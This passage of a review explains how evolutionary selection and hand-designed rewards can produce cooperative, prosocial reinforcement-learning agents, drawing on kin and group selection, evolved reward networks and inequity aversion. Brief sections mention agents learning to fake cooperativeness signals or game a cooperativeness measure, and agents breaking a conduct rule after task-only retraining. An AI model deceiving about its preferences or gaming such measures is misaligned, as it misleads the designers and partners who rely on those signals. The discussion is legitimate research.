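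At the other extreme, a designer could have each network play only against an exact copy of itself and then compare the networks' scores. Here r is 1. A helping network gets 2 points a round and a defecting network gets 0, so helping spreads whenever b is larger than c.

This holds for the copying step but not for ordinary reinforcement learning between copying steps. A learning agent treats its partner's action as part of the environment, so it learns that refusing to help brings more reward. Two copies can therefore learn to refuse each other help even though selection among whole networks would favour helpers. To benefit from a high r, the designer must let selection act on something that learning does not undo, such as the intrinsic reward.

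A high r also has a drawback. If agents meet only copies of themselves, their scores never depend on how they would treat other agents, so selection has no effect on that behaviour.

### An example of group selection

Biologists also explain altruism by group selection, in which groups with more altruists do better than other groups, even though altruists do worse than their neighbours inside each group. For example, one group of ten has nine helpers and another group of ten has one. Everyone has a baseline fitness of ten offspring. Each helper's help reduces its own fitness by one offspring and adds three in total to the fitness of the other nine members of its group, shared equally among them.

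A helper in the first group receives a ninth of 3 from each of eight other helpers, about 2.67 in all, and pays 1. Its fitness is 11.67. The one defector receives from all nine helpers and pays nothing, so its fitness is 13. The same arithmetic for the second group gives the following results:

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers before | 90% | 10% | 50% |
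| Average fitness of a helper | 11.67 | 9 | 11.4 |
| Average fitness of a defector | 13 | 10.33 | 10.6 |
| Total offspring | 118 | 102 | 220 |
| Helpers after | 89.0% | 8.8% | 51.8% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the first group, where most of the helpers live, has more offspring than the second.

The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate. If both keep growing under the same rules, the overall share of helpers rises to about 65 per cent after a dozen generations, as the first group comes to make up most of the population. But defectors keep spreading inside that group, and as the second group's share of the population shrinks, outgrowing it does less to raise the overall share of helpers. By the 25th generation helpers are below half again, and their share then falls towards zero.

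Helping lasts only if groups break up and re-form in a way that restores the differences between them. Shuffling everyone at random into new groups of ten doesn't achieve this, because a helper's companions are then no more likely to be helpers than a defector's are. New groups can differ if individuals tend to join others of their own type, or if each group starts with very few founders. Some small sets of founders will all be helpers by chance, and after several generations the members of such a group are close relatives. *Costly defense traits in structured populations* (2015) describes models in which groups of cooperators grow faster and so split sooner, or into more new groups. A designer could imitate this by scoring whole groups, dissolving them all, and starting each new group with copies of one or two members of a high-scoring group.

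### One theory or two?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether group selection is a separate process from kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes. Many think the two are different ways of describing the same births, and the example above shows why. Across the two groups, helpers make up on average 80 per cent of a helper's companions and 20 per cent of a defector's. So r is the difference, 0.6, and Hamilton's rule gives the helper an advantage of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. This equals the difference in the last column of the table, 11.4 − 10.6.

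According to *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, the current consensus appears to be that the theories are essentially equivalent and differ mostly in mathematical detail. However, *Costly defense traits in structured populations* treats both the general validity of Hamilton's rule and the importance of group selection as controversial, and adds that the rule is difficult to apply when nobody knows what fraction of the recipients are relatives.

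Who is right matters little for designing a training process, though kin selection suggests matching similar agents with each other, and group selection suggests rewarding groups for their total score. Neither change will favour helping that lowers the helper's own score unless the benefits go disproportionately to other helpers.

### From behaviour to preferences

The helpers described so far have no motive for helping. Economists study motives with a model called the indirect evolutionary approach. Each player has preferences, which may differ from their score in the game. These preferences determine how the player acts, the players' actions determine their scores, and the scores determine which preferences spread. Population-based training works this way when it mutates agents' intrinsic rewards but selects agents by their scores in the game.

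Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) used this approach in *Evolution of Preferences* to study players who meet at random, both when they can see each other's preferences and when they can't.

If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning that neither player could score more by changing only their own action. In the donation game, the only such outcome is mutual refusal. Players can refuse without being completely selfish. A player who values each of the other's points at 0.3 of their own would still count helping as a net loss of 0.1, so this player also refuses and gets the same score as a selfish one. Selection therefore neither removes nor strengthens such mild concern.

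If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. This rules out mutual refusal, since both players would do better if both helped. In a population where everyone refuses, helping could begin with a mutant that wants to help only partners who share its preferences. It refuses to help ordinary partners and gets 0, as they do, but two mutants who meet get 2 each, so the mutants spread. An agent that wanted to help everybody would fail at this stage because it would lose a point in nearly every encounter.

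This gives designers a reason to let agents inspect one another's reward functions. Ngo's thought experiment about ancestors who could look into each other's minds rests on the same idea, which is much easier to carry out with programs than with people. However, the motive that spreads this way may be concern for agents with similar preferences, which is narrower than the concern that the proposals in the previous section are meant to produce.

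Dekel and colleagues found that an inefficient equilibrium can become unstable even if players only occasionally get a signal that fully reveals their partner's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this is no longer true when the signal carries almost no information, however often players receive it. A mutant that relied on such a signal would often help non-mutants by mistake, because nearly all of its partners are non-mutants while mutants are rare.

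Agents may also learn to fake the signal, because an agent that looked like a helper but refused to help would outscore the real helpers. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites a 2019 model by Heller and Mohlin in which preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them. A reward function that other agents can read directly is harder to fake than behaviour, but only if it controls what the agent does.

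### "What if everyone did this?"

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden and dropped the assumption that players meet at random. They found that selection favours a particular mixture of self-interest and morality. Write π(x, y) for the score of a player who does x while the partner does y. A player with these preferences tries to maximise

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

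The first term is the player's actual score. The second is the score the player would get if the partner also did x. The degree of morality is κ. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with κ = 1 always acts as it would want everyone to act. Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment r, provided the player has a single best reply in equilibrium. If the range of possible mutants is wide enough, selection removes preferences that make a player behave differently from one with κ = r.

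A rare mutant that does x meets another mutant with probability r and an ordinary member of the population with probability 1 − r, so its average score is (1 − r) · π(x, y) + r · π(x, x). Players with κ = r already maximise this quantity, so a mutant that does something else can't score higher.

In the donation game, helping changes the first score by −c and the second by b − c. The total change is −(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c) = κb − c, so the player helps when κb > c. If κ equals r, this is Hamilton's rule, now applied as a preference. In other games, the shift to cooperation can be gradual as κ rises. Alger and Weibull give the example of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for being exploited. Players never cooperate if κ is at most one quarter, always cooperate if it is at least two thirds, and cooperate some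 of the time in between.

In this model, raising the benefit of helping, b, makes agents help more without making them more moral. Suppose r is 0.2, so that the stable degree of morality, κ, is also 0.2. Agents with this preference refuse to help when b is 3, because 0.2 × 3 is less than 1. If the designer raises b to 6, they start to help, but κ is still 0.2, so they will refuse again when b returns to 3. To make the agents more moral, the designer has to increase the assortment.

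### Morality or altruism?

The "what if everyone did this?" term in this model contains the player's own hypothetical score but not the partner's welfare, so this morality is not prosocial motivation. An altruist instead gives some weight w to the partner's actual score. In the donation game, the threshold for helping is c/b for both w and κ, so an altruist with w = 0.5 and a moralist with κ = 0.5 always make the same choice. Their choices in this game therefore could not show which of the two the training had produced, however many rounds they played.

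Other games can separate them, such as one that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull. Two players score only if they choose different actions, in which case the one who chooses the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everyone chooses the first action, everyone scores nothing. An altruistic visitor would choose the second action, which gives the local 2 points. So would a selfish visitor, who earns 1 that way instead of 0. A visitor with κ = 1 asks what would be best if everyone did it, concludes that everyone should toss a coin to choose, and does so. The local then gets 2 only half the time, and would be better off meeting the selfish visitor.

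Akdeniz and colleagues argue that selection does not reliably favour morality over altruism. If it did, concern for others would be harder to evolve. They found that Alger and Weibull's definition can count moral preferences as stable even when the game has no equilibrium, and so no scores to compare. They tried two ways of fixing this by letting players randomise. With the first, moralists and altruists behaved differently, and altruists could invade a population of moralists, but moralists could not invade a population of altruists. With the second, moralists resisted invasion, but everything they did in equilibrium was also an equilibrium among altruists. A later model by Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) allows a player to have both moral and altruistic motives. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) uses this model.

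The theory permits altruism without guaranteeing it, because selection acts on scores, and agents with different motives get the same score if they behave the same way in the games they play. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) similarly argues that, in evolution generally, enough assortment in symmetric social dilemmas selects the behaviour that the Golden Rule recommends, even if no agent consciously follows the rule. A designer who wants altruists would need to include games like Rubinstein's, in which altruists and moralists act differently, and arrange the matching so that the altruists score higher. Alternatively, the designer could restrict the intrinsic reward to a weight on other agents' points and let selection set only the size of that weight.

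Either way, agents may learn to care only about certain partners. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with business students who form partnerships after graduating. In one class of a hundred, new teaching changes the values of forty students on average, and half of all partnerships are between classmates. For a student with the new values, the probability that a given classmate shares them is 39/99, or about 0.39, and the probability that a partner does is about 0.2. If graduates can't tell who was in their class, the stable degree of morality is 0.2, which is too low for helping in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If they can tell, it is 0.39 towards classmates and zero towards everyone else, so they help only their classmates. To avoid such selective concern, a designer would have to stop agents from working out which partners are likely to share their disposition, which more capable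 agents will do better.

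## Selecting cooperative agents in reinforcement learning

Selection can favour helping if cooperators mostly meet each other or if it scores whole groups, as long as it acts on something that ordinary learning does not undo. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tried both arrangements in an experiment first published in 2018, which is the closest test so far of the proposal to breed prosocial agents.

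### Fast learning inside slow evolution

The five players drawn from the population of 50 learned by reinforcement during a game, while their intrinsic rewards stayed fixed. Population-based training copied and mutated those rewards over many games.

This division addresses the delay between an action and its consequences. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples at once, but the shortage may come hundreds of steps later. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a loss 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent of an immediate one, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. Fitness counts every apple equally, no matter when in the game it is collected. Evolution can therefore favour an intrinsic reward that discourages the agent from stripping the patch when it has the chance.

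Player i learned from the total reward

rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + u(fᵢ).

Here rᵢᴱ is the extrinsic reward, meaning apples minus tagging penalties, and fᵢ is a list of five numbers that show how well each player is doing, with player i's own number first. A very small neural network, the reward network, turns the list into intrinsic reward:

u(f) = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

Each of the two terms is a weighted sum of the five numbers plus a constant b, or zero if that total is negative. The numbers v₁ and v₂ determine how strongly each term affects the reward, and in which direction. The network has 14 adjustable numbers, and a mutation moved them up or down by 0.1.

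This formula also allows agents that aren't kind. If v₁ and v₂ are negative, an agent loses reward when the others do well, and if both are zero, it learns only from its own score. But the designers let intrinsic reward depend only on the players' rewards, so evolution could only select for how agents valued their own or other players' success.

Wang and colleagues tried two versions of the list. In the retrospective version, a player's number is a running total of its extrinsic rewards. At every step the total shrinks by 2.5 per cent and the new reward is added, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. In the prospective version, the number is the player's own forecast of its future extrinsic reward, which its network already learns to make. An agent can therefore be rewarded when others have eaten or are predicted to eat.

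Small weights can have large effects in the retrospective version because an apple stays in the total for many steps. For example, if an agent gets 0.035 points per step for each unit in another player's total and the discount factor is 0.99, an apple that the other player eats is worth about one point to the agent, the same as the game gives it for eating an apple itself.

### Matching cooperators and sharing a reward network

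In the simplest design with reward networks, each agent had its own network, and that agent's score determined whether the network survived. When partners are chosen at random, this design should produce selfish reward networks, for the reasons given in the previous section.

One remedy was to rank the agents by how cooperative they had recently been, using the rough measures described earlier, and put agents of similar rank into the same game. Wang and colleagues call this a "greenbeard" strategy, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The strategy requires a reliable signal of cooperativeness, which they obtained by measuring behaviour directly. A later section discusses how agents can game such a measure.

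The other remedy kept random matching and changed the unit of selection. The team split each agent into a policy network, which chooses actions, and a reward network, and kept a separate population of each:

1. Draw five policy networks and one reward network.
2. Give all five players that same reward network, and let them play and learn.
3. Score each policy network by its own player's return, meaning the total extrinsic reward from the game. Score the reward network by the sum of all five returns.
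4. Copy and mutate within each population separately.

In this design, a selfish reward network never shares a game with a generous one, so it cannot benefit from the other's generosity. This amounts to an assortment of r = 1 for the reward networks. Because pairing is random, each reward network also has to work with many different policies. The policy networks still compete on their individual scores, so copying still favours free-riders, while learning pushes every policy towards whatever the shared network rewards.

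### Returns, equality and tagging

With the retrospective version, the group's total return came out as follows:

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| By cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

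A group in Harvest gets a return of 400 if everyone picks as fast as possible. The shared reward network did about as well as both matching agents by cooperativeness and an earlier hand-designed reward that penalised inequality.

Grouping agents by cooperativeness without giving them a reward network left returns at the same level as random matching. The likely reason is that a learning agent cannot connect what it does in one game with the partners it gets in the next. An agent still collects fewer apples within a game when it cleans, so learning gradually removes any tendency to clean, but it does not remove an intrinsic reward.

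Partner selection can influence selfish agents if it affects the reward they learn from. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that two well-known rules for selecting partners promote cooperation among agents that learn in small steps towards higher reward. In a population that starts out uncooperative, this works only if the agents differ from one another, because there are no better partners to choose when all are equally uncooperative. Designers who rely on partner selection therefore have to keep some variety in the population, which population-based training tends to reduce by copying the most successful agents.

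The moderate gain in Harvest from individual reward networks need not have involved any concern for others. A reward network selected for its own agent's score might still make that agent more patient, which can preserve some apples for the agent itself. Wang and colleagues concluded that individual networks tend to evolve selfishly when partners are chosen at random.

Forecasts worked less well than recent rewards. With a shared network, the prospective version still beat the baseline, but its returns were generally lower and less stable. Agents first have to learn to forecast their own rewards, and until then their forecasts are of little use to the others. Letting learning signals pass between agents through the forecasts raised returns a great deal, but the agents were then no longer learning separately, so the team did not pursue this version.

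Total return does not show how the players divided the apples. Wang and colleagues measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, which equals 1 when all players have the same amount. In Harvest, equality was very high with the retrospective shared network and lower with the prospective one. In Cleanup, it tended to be lower than in Harvest and fluctuated during training even when returns were high. The team notes that equality is not necessarily optimal in Cleanup, where a group can do well if some players clean while others eat.

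The team ranked agents by their cleaning in order to match them, but did not report cleaning as a result. High returns in Cleanup show that somebody cleaned, because no apples grow otherwise, but they don't show whether the players took turns or a few did most of the work.

Tagging was much rarer in Cleanup than in Harvest. In Harvest, agents with prospective or individual networks tagged each other more than agents with the retrospective shared network, which explains part of the difference in returns. Harvest players without a reward network collected apples extremely quickly, while those with one spread their collection over more of the game.

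### What the evolved rewards valued

Wang and colleagues also examined the reward networks directly, which was easier because they were so small. After 150 million training steps in Cleanup, one of the two v values in the retrospective shared networks had evolved to near zero, leaving effectively one term. They interpret this to mean that the agents simply found it rewarding when other players got rewards.

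In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. The team suggests that this game needed a more complex reward that kept other agents from over-exploiting the apples. A made-up example shows how two opposing terms can do this. Let x be a weighted sum of everyone's recent rewards, and let

u = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 10).

The intrinsic reward rises with x up to 10, then falls. It is 5 at x = 5, 10 at x = 10, 5 at x = 15, and −5 at x = 25. An agent with this reward gains when the group eats moderately and loses when the group eats too fast.

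The weights inside the sums were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Because the matching was random, a different agent was third on the list each time, so there was no evolutionary pressure to treat that position differently from the others.

The reward that evolved in Cleanup comes close to prosocial motivation. Another player's apple adds to the agent's reward even if the agent never eats, so the agent is rewarded for the other's outcome itself, not as a means to more apples. The Harvest reward is harder to describe as concern for others. An agent that loses reward when others eat a lot is protecting the supply of apples, which benefits the others in the long run but could also make the agent hostile to a player who needs more than the rest.

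A reward shapes what an agent learns, but the agent may learn habits that fit the training games without acquiring a general motive to pursue what was rewarded. Wang and colleagues did not test the trained agents among selfish strangers, or in a game where the familiar ways of helping no longer worked. Either test would have shown more about what the agents had learned.

### How much of the result came from selection

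The experiment showed that evolution can produce agents that value other players' rewards in two grid worlds, either by matching agents on measured cooperativeness or by selecting shared reward networks on the group's total return. The designers defined success as that total and gave every reward network complete and accurate information about all five players' rewards.

Some of the improvement may come from the information that the intrinsic rewards gave agents. When choosing an action, each agent could see the latest intrinsic reward it had received and could use it to judge roughly how the others were doing. It might use this signal to decide when to clean, for instance. Wang and colleagues compare the evolved rewards to a form of communication. They did not separate the effect of this information from the effect of the reward itself, which an experimenter could do by showing agents the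 signal without counting it as reward.

Agents outside a laboratory will rarely know each other's rewards. The team proposed testing noisier signals, comparable to a smile or a frown, and then testing deception. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation among agents that cannot observe others' rewards at all.

A simpler alternative to evolving agents to value the group's success is to reward each agent with the group's score. The usual objection, as Du and colleagues explain, is that a single score doesn't show which agent's action earned it, so an agent may get credit for a teammate's work or blame for a teammate's mistake. Wang and colleagues give agents a more detailed signal and use evolution to find a different balance for each game. But they did not compare their agents with agents trained directly on the group's total.

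Direct training may be a stronger alternative to evolving rewards than it once seemed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a team of language models on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution, and the agents learn roles and a hierarchy that the designers did not fix in advance. The paper cites earlier results from the video game StarCraft, in which agents trained on the team reward alone matched agents trained with more elaborate methods of assigning credit. If that holds generally, a designer who only wants cooperation could skip evolving a reward. Evolving the reward is still interesting because it produces a preference that researchers can inspect and move to other agents.

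The designer has to choose how to measure the group's success. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used two different measures. A coding agent repeatedly revised the instructions and tools that a second AI system used to write programs for playing Cleanup and a similar apple-gathering game. The process kept a revision only if it raised the chosen measure. In eight runs the measure was the group's total return, and in four runs, all in Cleanup, it was the return of the worst-off player.

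All four runs that selected for the worst-off player produced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning, and none of the other eight did. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, equality in Cleanup was 0.98 under the worst-off measure and 0.55 under the total. The fairer groups' total return was only about 1 per cent lower, at 3.16 points per step against 3.20.

One program controlled all ten players in Gallego's version of Cleanup, so no player had its own incentive to free-ride and the game was no longer a true dilemma. The result therefore only shows what selection produces once cooperation is possible. It suggests that the low equality in Wang and colleagues' Cleanup games may have come partly from selecting on total reward, which doesn't depend on how much of the reward the cleaners get.

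### Rewarding agents for genetic similarity

There seems to be no published replication of Wang and colleagues' experiment. Later researchers have mostly changed the source of the social reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, derived it from Hamilton's idea that helping a relative can spread an organism's own genes. Each of their agents has a genotype, a short string of numbers that does nothing except determine how much the agent values the others. The similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their strings match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h:

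rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) · rⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

Agents with the strings 1111 and 1110 match in three of four places, so each counts the other's points at three quarters of their value. In the donation game, an agent that helps loses c points and gives the other agent b points. If h is the fraction of places that match, helping changes the agent's reward by hb − c, so the agent should help when h is greater than c/b.

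The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six zeros and ones. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma of this form with all the others and learned a separate response to each opponent. Agents could recognise their opponents but could not see their genotypes or remember their past actions. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b, whether they began as cooperators, defectors or a mixture. When Rosseau and colleagues removed the other agents' payoffs from the reward, all the agents defected.

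With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent should help the 41 of the other 63 agents that share at least three of its six genes. It neither gains nor loses by helping the 15 that share two, and it should refuse to help the remaining seven.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each had to treat them all alike. The agents were divided into eight communities of eight, and all members of a community had the same genotype. Each agent had nine neighbours on average. Cooperation increased as a larger share of an agent's neighbours came from its own community, and as the benefit of helping rose relative to the loss to the helper. This is the effect of limited dispersal described in the previous section. Some cooperation appeared even without the genetic term in the reward.

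Although Rosseau and colleagues write about evolution, their experiment included no selection. The genotypes never changed, no agent had offspring, and the researchers wrote the concern for relatives into the reward. The agents followed Hamilton's rule, but this mainly shows that simple learners can find the best action under a reward that already contains the rule.

Their h also differs from the r in Hamilton's rule, which measures only similarity above the population's average. This difference would matter if selection did operate. Two random agents in the first experiment share half their genes on average, so an h of one half corresponds to an r of zero. If a gene for helping is as likely to match as any other gene, r is 2h − 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection would then favour helping only when h is above two thirds, which means sharing at least five of the six genes. Only six of the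 other 63 agents share that many, whereas the built-in reward favours helping 41 of them.

The team plans to let populations evolve in Neural MMO, a game world in which agents gather food and water, fight and reproduce. This would test whether a reward based on similarity leads to richer social behaviour, but not whether selection produces that reward, because the researchers would again supply it.

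### Selection by survival

Other researchers have run selection without scoring the agents. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) put up to 2,500 agents in a grid world where plants grow back over time. Agents lose energy over time and when they act, and die when it runs out. An agent with at least 85 units of energy can use 30 to produce one offspring, which inherits its neural network with small random changes. An agent can also give a neighbour 20 units, the energy in one plant. The agents don't learn during their lives, so only births and deaths can change how the population behaves.

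Feeding an infant does not directly benefit the parent. The researchers varied how hard it was for infants to survive, for example by making their attempts to eat fail more often, and ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting. When being fed extended an infant's life more, agents fed others more and favored their own offspring more strongly, beyond what chance encounters would explain. This increase in lifespan accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, on a logarithmic scale, and about an eighth of the variation in how strongly agents favored their offspring.

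These are correlations across simulations, and infants that got food may have lived longer partly for other reasons, such as having a parent in a good location. Two changes to the simulations give more direct evidence about the cause. In one set, agents could no longer recognise their offspring. In another, infants appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the relationship between benefit and feeding, but random birthplaces weakened it more, so staying close to relatives mattered more than recognising them.

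This gives some support to the parental account of how caring began, since selection favoured helping the young when they needed it most. But Taylor-Davies and colleagues evolved behaviour directly, in agents that have no reward, so the experiment cannot show that parents came to value their infants' survival.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) lets rewards evolve through birth and death. Its simulated prey eat scattered food and avoid predators. An animal inherits four numbers that determine how much reward it gets from eating, moving, being near prey and being near a predator. It does not inherit its parent's skills, so it must learn how to behave from scratch. This setup is closer to biology than population-based training.

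In the standard setting, the prey evolved for nearly 500 generations in each of five runs. In most runs, they evolved a positive reward for being near other prey. In one run, the population split into two lineages. One lived in larger groups, while the other tended to keep apart and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other.

The environment strongly affected whether prey evolved to like company. Prey evolved a stronger liking for company when predators had a wider reach and so caught them more easily. When food was scarcer, more prey evolved to dislike each other. In a separate world with dangerous pits instead of predators, the reward for being near others became negative in all five reported runs.

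A reward for being near others is also very different from concern for them. The reward depends on how close another animal is and would be the same if that animal were starving. Prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation cannot feed or rescue each other, and a prey that joins a group may do so because it is safer there. The result does show that selection can produce a social reward without a designer scoring the group, and that it can produce the opposite reward when living together brings more competition than safety.

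### When the selection pressure changes

In all these evolutionary experiments, the rules stayed the same throughout each run. But a developer who bred agents in games would then train them for paid work, where cooperation might no longer affect which agents survived. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a similar change in a mathematical model. Its agents choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only copies that take the action rewarded in that generation reproduce.

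All copies face the same conditions at once. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. A single copy succeeds most often by always choosing the task, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time on average. Such selection preserves good conduct only in proportion to how often the environment rewards it.

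The researchers then let agents learn the right balance from human rewards, and moved them to an environment that rewarded only the task. If an agent retained all its past experience, then the more experience of human rewards it had, the more task-only training it took to reverse what it had learned. Agents with limited memory were less protected. Even agents with full memory could begin breaking the rule well before their overall tendency had reversed. Brennan and colleagues modelled obedience to a rule, not concern for others, and used only small neural networks. Nobody has yet run the corresponding test on agents that evolved a taste for others' rewards, which would mean continuing to train them after the group's return has stopped counting.

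## Building concern for others into an agent's reward

Evolving a reward takes many agents and a lot of training. A designer can instead write the reward by hand, so that an agent gains when others do well, and then train the agent as usual. This lets researchers vary one kind of concern at a time and compare how the agents behave.

### How much weight is enough

The simplest version adds the other agents' rewards to the agent's own, multiplied by a weight w:

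uᵢ = rᵢ + w · Σ rⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

As in the earlier example, helping in the donation game increases the agent's reward when w is greater than c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. The designer chooses w, so selection doesn't have to favour it.

Some researchers instead use two weights that sum to one, with 1 − λ on the agent's own reward and λ on the other agent's. Helping then increases the agent's weighted reward when λb > (1 − λ)c, or λ > c/(b + c), which is one quarter in the running example. An agent with λ = 0.25 weights the other's points one third as much as its own, so it is equivalent to an agent with w = 1/3. To compare papers that use λ with papers that use w, we have to convert with w = λ/(1 − λ).

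In larger groups, many designers use the average of the others' rewards, so that concern for others doesn't outweigh the agent's own reward as the group grows. Averaging weakens the incentive to help one individual, but not the incentive to do work that benefits everyone, such as cleaning the river. In a group of five, giving 3 points to one player raises the others' average by only 0.75, so w would have to be above 4/3 for the agent to gain by giving.

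### Prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer gave agents this kind of reward in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* (2018). In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both try, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting a stag alone yields nothing. A selfish hunter should hunt the stag only if the chance that the partner will too is above 3/4. A hunter with w = 1 also counts what the partner would lose by hunting the stag alone, so it should hunt the stag when that chance is above 3/8.

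In a stag hunt, agents that start out acting at random are more likely to end up hunting stags together if they are prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer reported that making even one agent prosocial increased the chance of good outcomes and could raise that agent's own long-run score.

This result depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a hare is worth less than half a stag, so nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, and the only obstacle to cooperation is fear that the partner won't cooperate. Greed is also an obstacle in the donation game, where a single prosocial agent would lose a point every round to a selfish partner, who would have no reason to change.

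### Inequity aversion

In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, following a model from economics. This is the hand-designed reward that Wang and colleagues' evolved networks roughly matched. For N players, the reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

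Here e is a running total of a player's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The weight α sets an agent's penalty for having a lower e than other players, and β sets its penalty for having a higher one.

In one round of the donation game, an agent that exploits a helper gets 3 points and ends up 4 points ahead, so its total reward is 3 − 4β. This is less than the 2 points from mutual help if β is above one quarter. Helping a partner who refuses gives −1 − 4α, which is always worse than refusing. An agent with β above one quarter therefore helps only if its partner does, which turns the donation game into a kind of Stag Hunt. A prosocial agent with w above one third would help in either case.

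Hughes and colleagues found that penalizing agents for being ahead of others led them to share the work in Cleanup. In Harvest, penalizing agents for being behind gave them a reason to tag others who took too many apples, and the threat of being tagged protected the supply.

Later experiments found that both weights can backfire. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested inequity-averse agents with full information about each other's rewards. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents stopped eating. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, inequity-averse agents either almost stopped gathering apples or tagged one another, and the group's average return was −1,935. The inequity penalty depends only on differences between agents' rewards,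 so it is zero even when every agent gets nothing.

### Mixed social preferences

Psychologists use an angle, called social value orientation, to describe how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. At 0 degrees a person cares only about their own outcome, at 45 degrees about both equally, and at 90 degrees only about the other person's. The weight w is the tangent of this angle, so in the running example, helping is worthwhile when the angle is greater than about 18 degrees.

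McKee and colleagues gave agents such orientations in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and compared populations with uniform and varied orientations. They reported that agents trained in varied populations learned policies that performed better and worked in more situations. This suggests that an agent may learn more from a mixture of generous and selfish partners than from equally generous ones.

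A preference of this kind does not determine who does the work. When *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* gave agents a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards in Cleanup, the group split into agents that ate and agents that cleaned. Pure benevolence, in which an agent gains whenever the others' average rises, had the same effect. Five benevolent agents that could see each other's true rewards gathered 1,530 apples, the most of any group, but the poorest agent got nothing for the whole run, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Adding up rewards makes an agent indifferent to who gets them, so the sacrifice tends to fall on whichever agents happen to learn to clean.

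All three early methods also require each agent to read the others' rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### Coupling one agent's state to another's

Yoshida and Man built concern on something closer to a bodily need. Their agents learn to reduce their drive, D, which grows as their energy moves away from a set point. Under affective empathy,

D = D(own) + 0.5 · D(partner).

In the simple food-sharing game described at the start, drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. Eating therefore reduces a hungry Possessor's drive by about 2.94. Feeding a hungry Partner reduces the coupled drive by half as much, 1.47. The Possessor does better by eating first if both are hungry, but gains by passing food if only the Partner is hungry.

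The game imitates experiments by Frans de Waal in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two harder worlds tested whether agents would still help when helping took a series of actions.

The first world was a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner trapped at the left. To help, the Possessor had to pick up food, carry it past the point where the Possessor could have eaten it, and hand it over. Energy fell by 0.003 a step, a meal restored 0.1, and the run ended if either agent's energy moved more than 1 from the set point. In the second world, the agents moved freely in a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move and depended on the other agent to bring it food. Accidents occasionally reduced an agent's energy to that level.

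The results matched those of the simple game. Coupled agents learned to help. Selfish agents and agents that could only observe the other's energy did not, and their runs stayed short. In one recorded sequence in the field, an agent fetched food and fed it to an immobilised partner, which could then move again.

The run ended if either agent died, but this gave the selfish agents little reason to help each other. Reward came from changes in drive, so the gains from recovery roughly cancelled the losses from getting hungry, and a longer run in itself added little reward. In the field, an agent could also have benefited later from a partner it had rescued, but this possible benefit did not lead the selfish agents to cooperate. Reciprocity is therefore a less likely explanation for the coupled agents' behaviour.

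### Reading another's state from outward signs

So far the simulation had given each agent the other's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man next replaced this with an outward expression, somewhat like a face:

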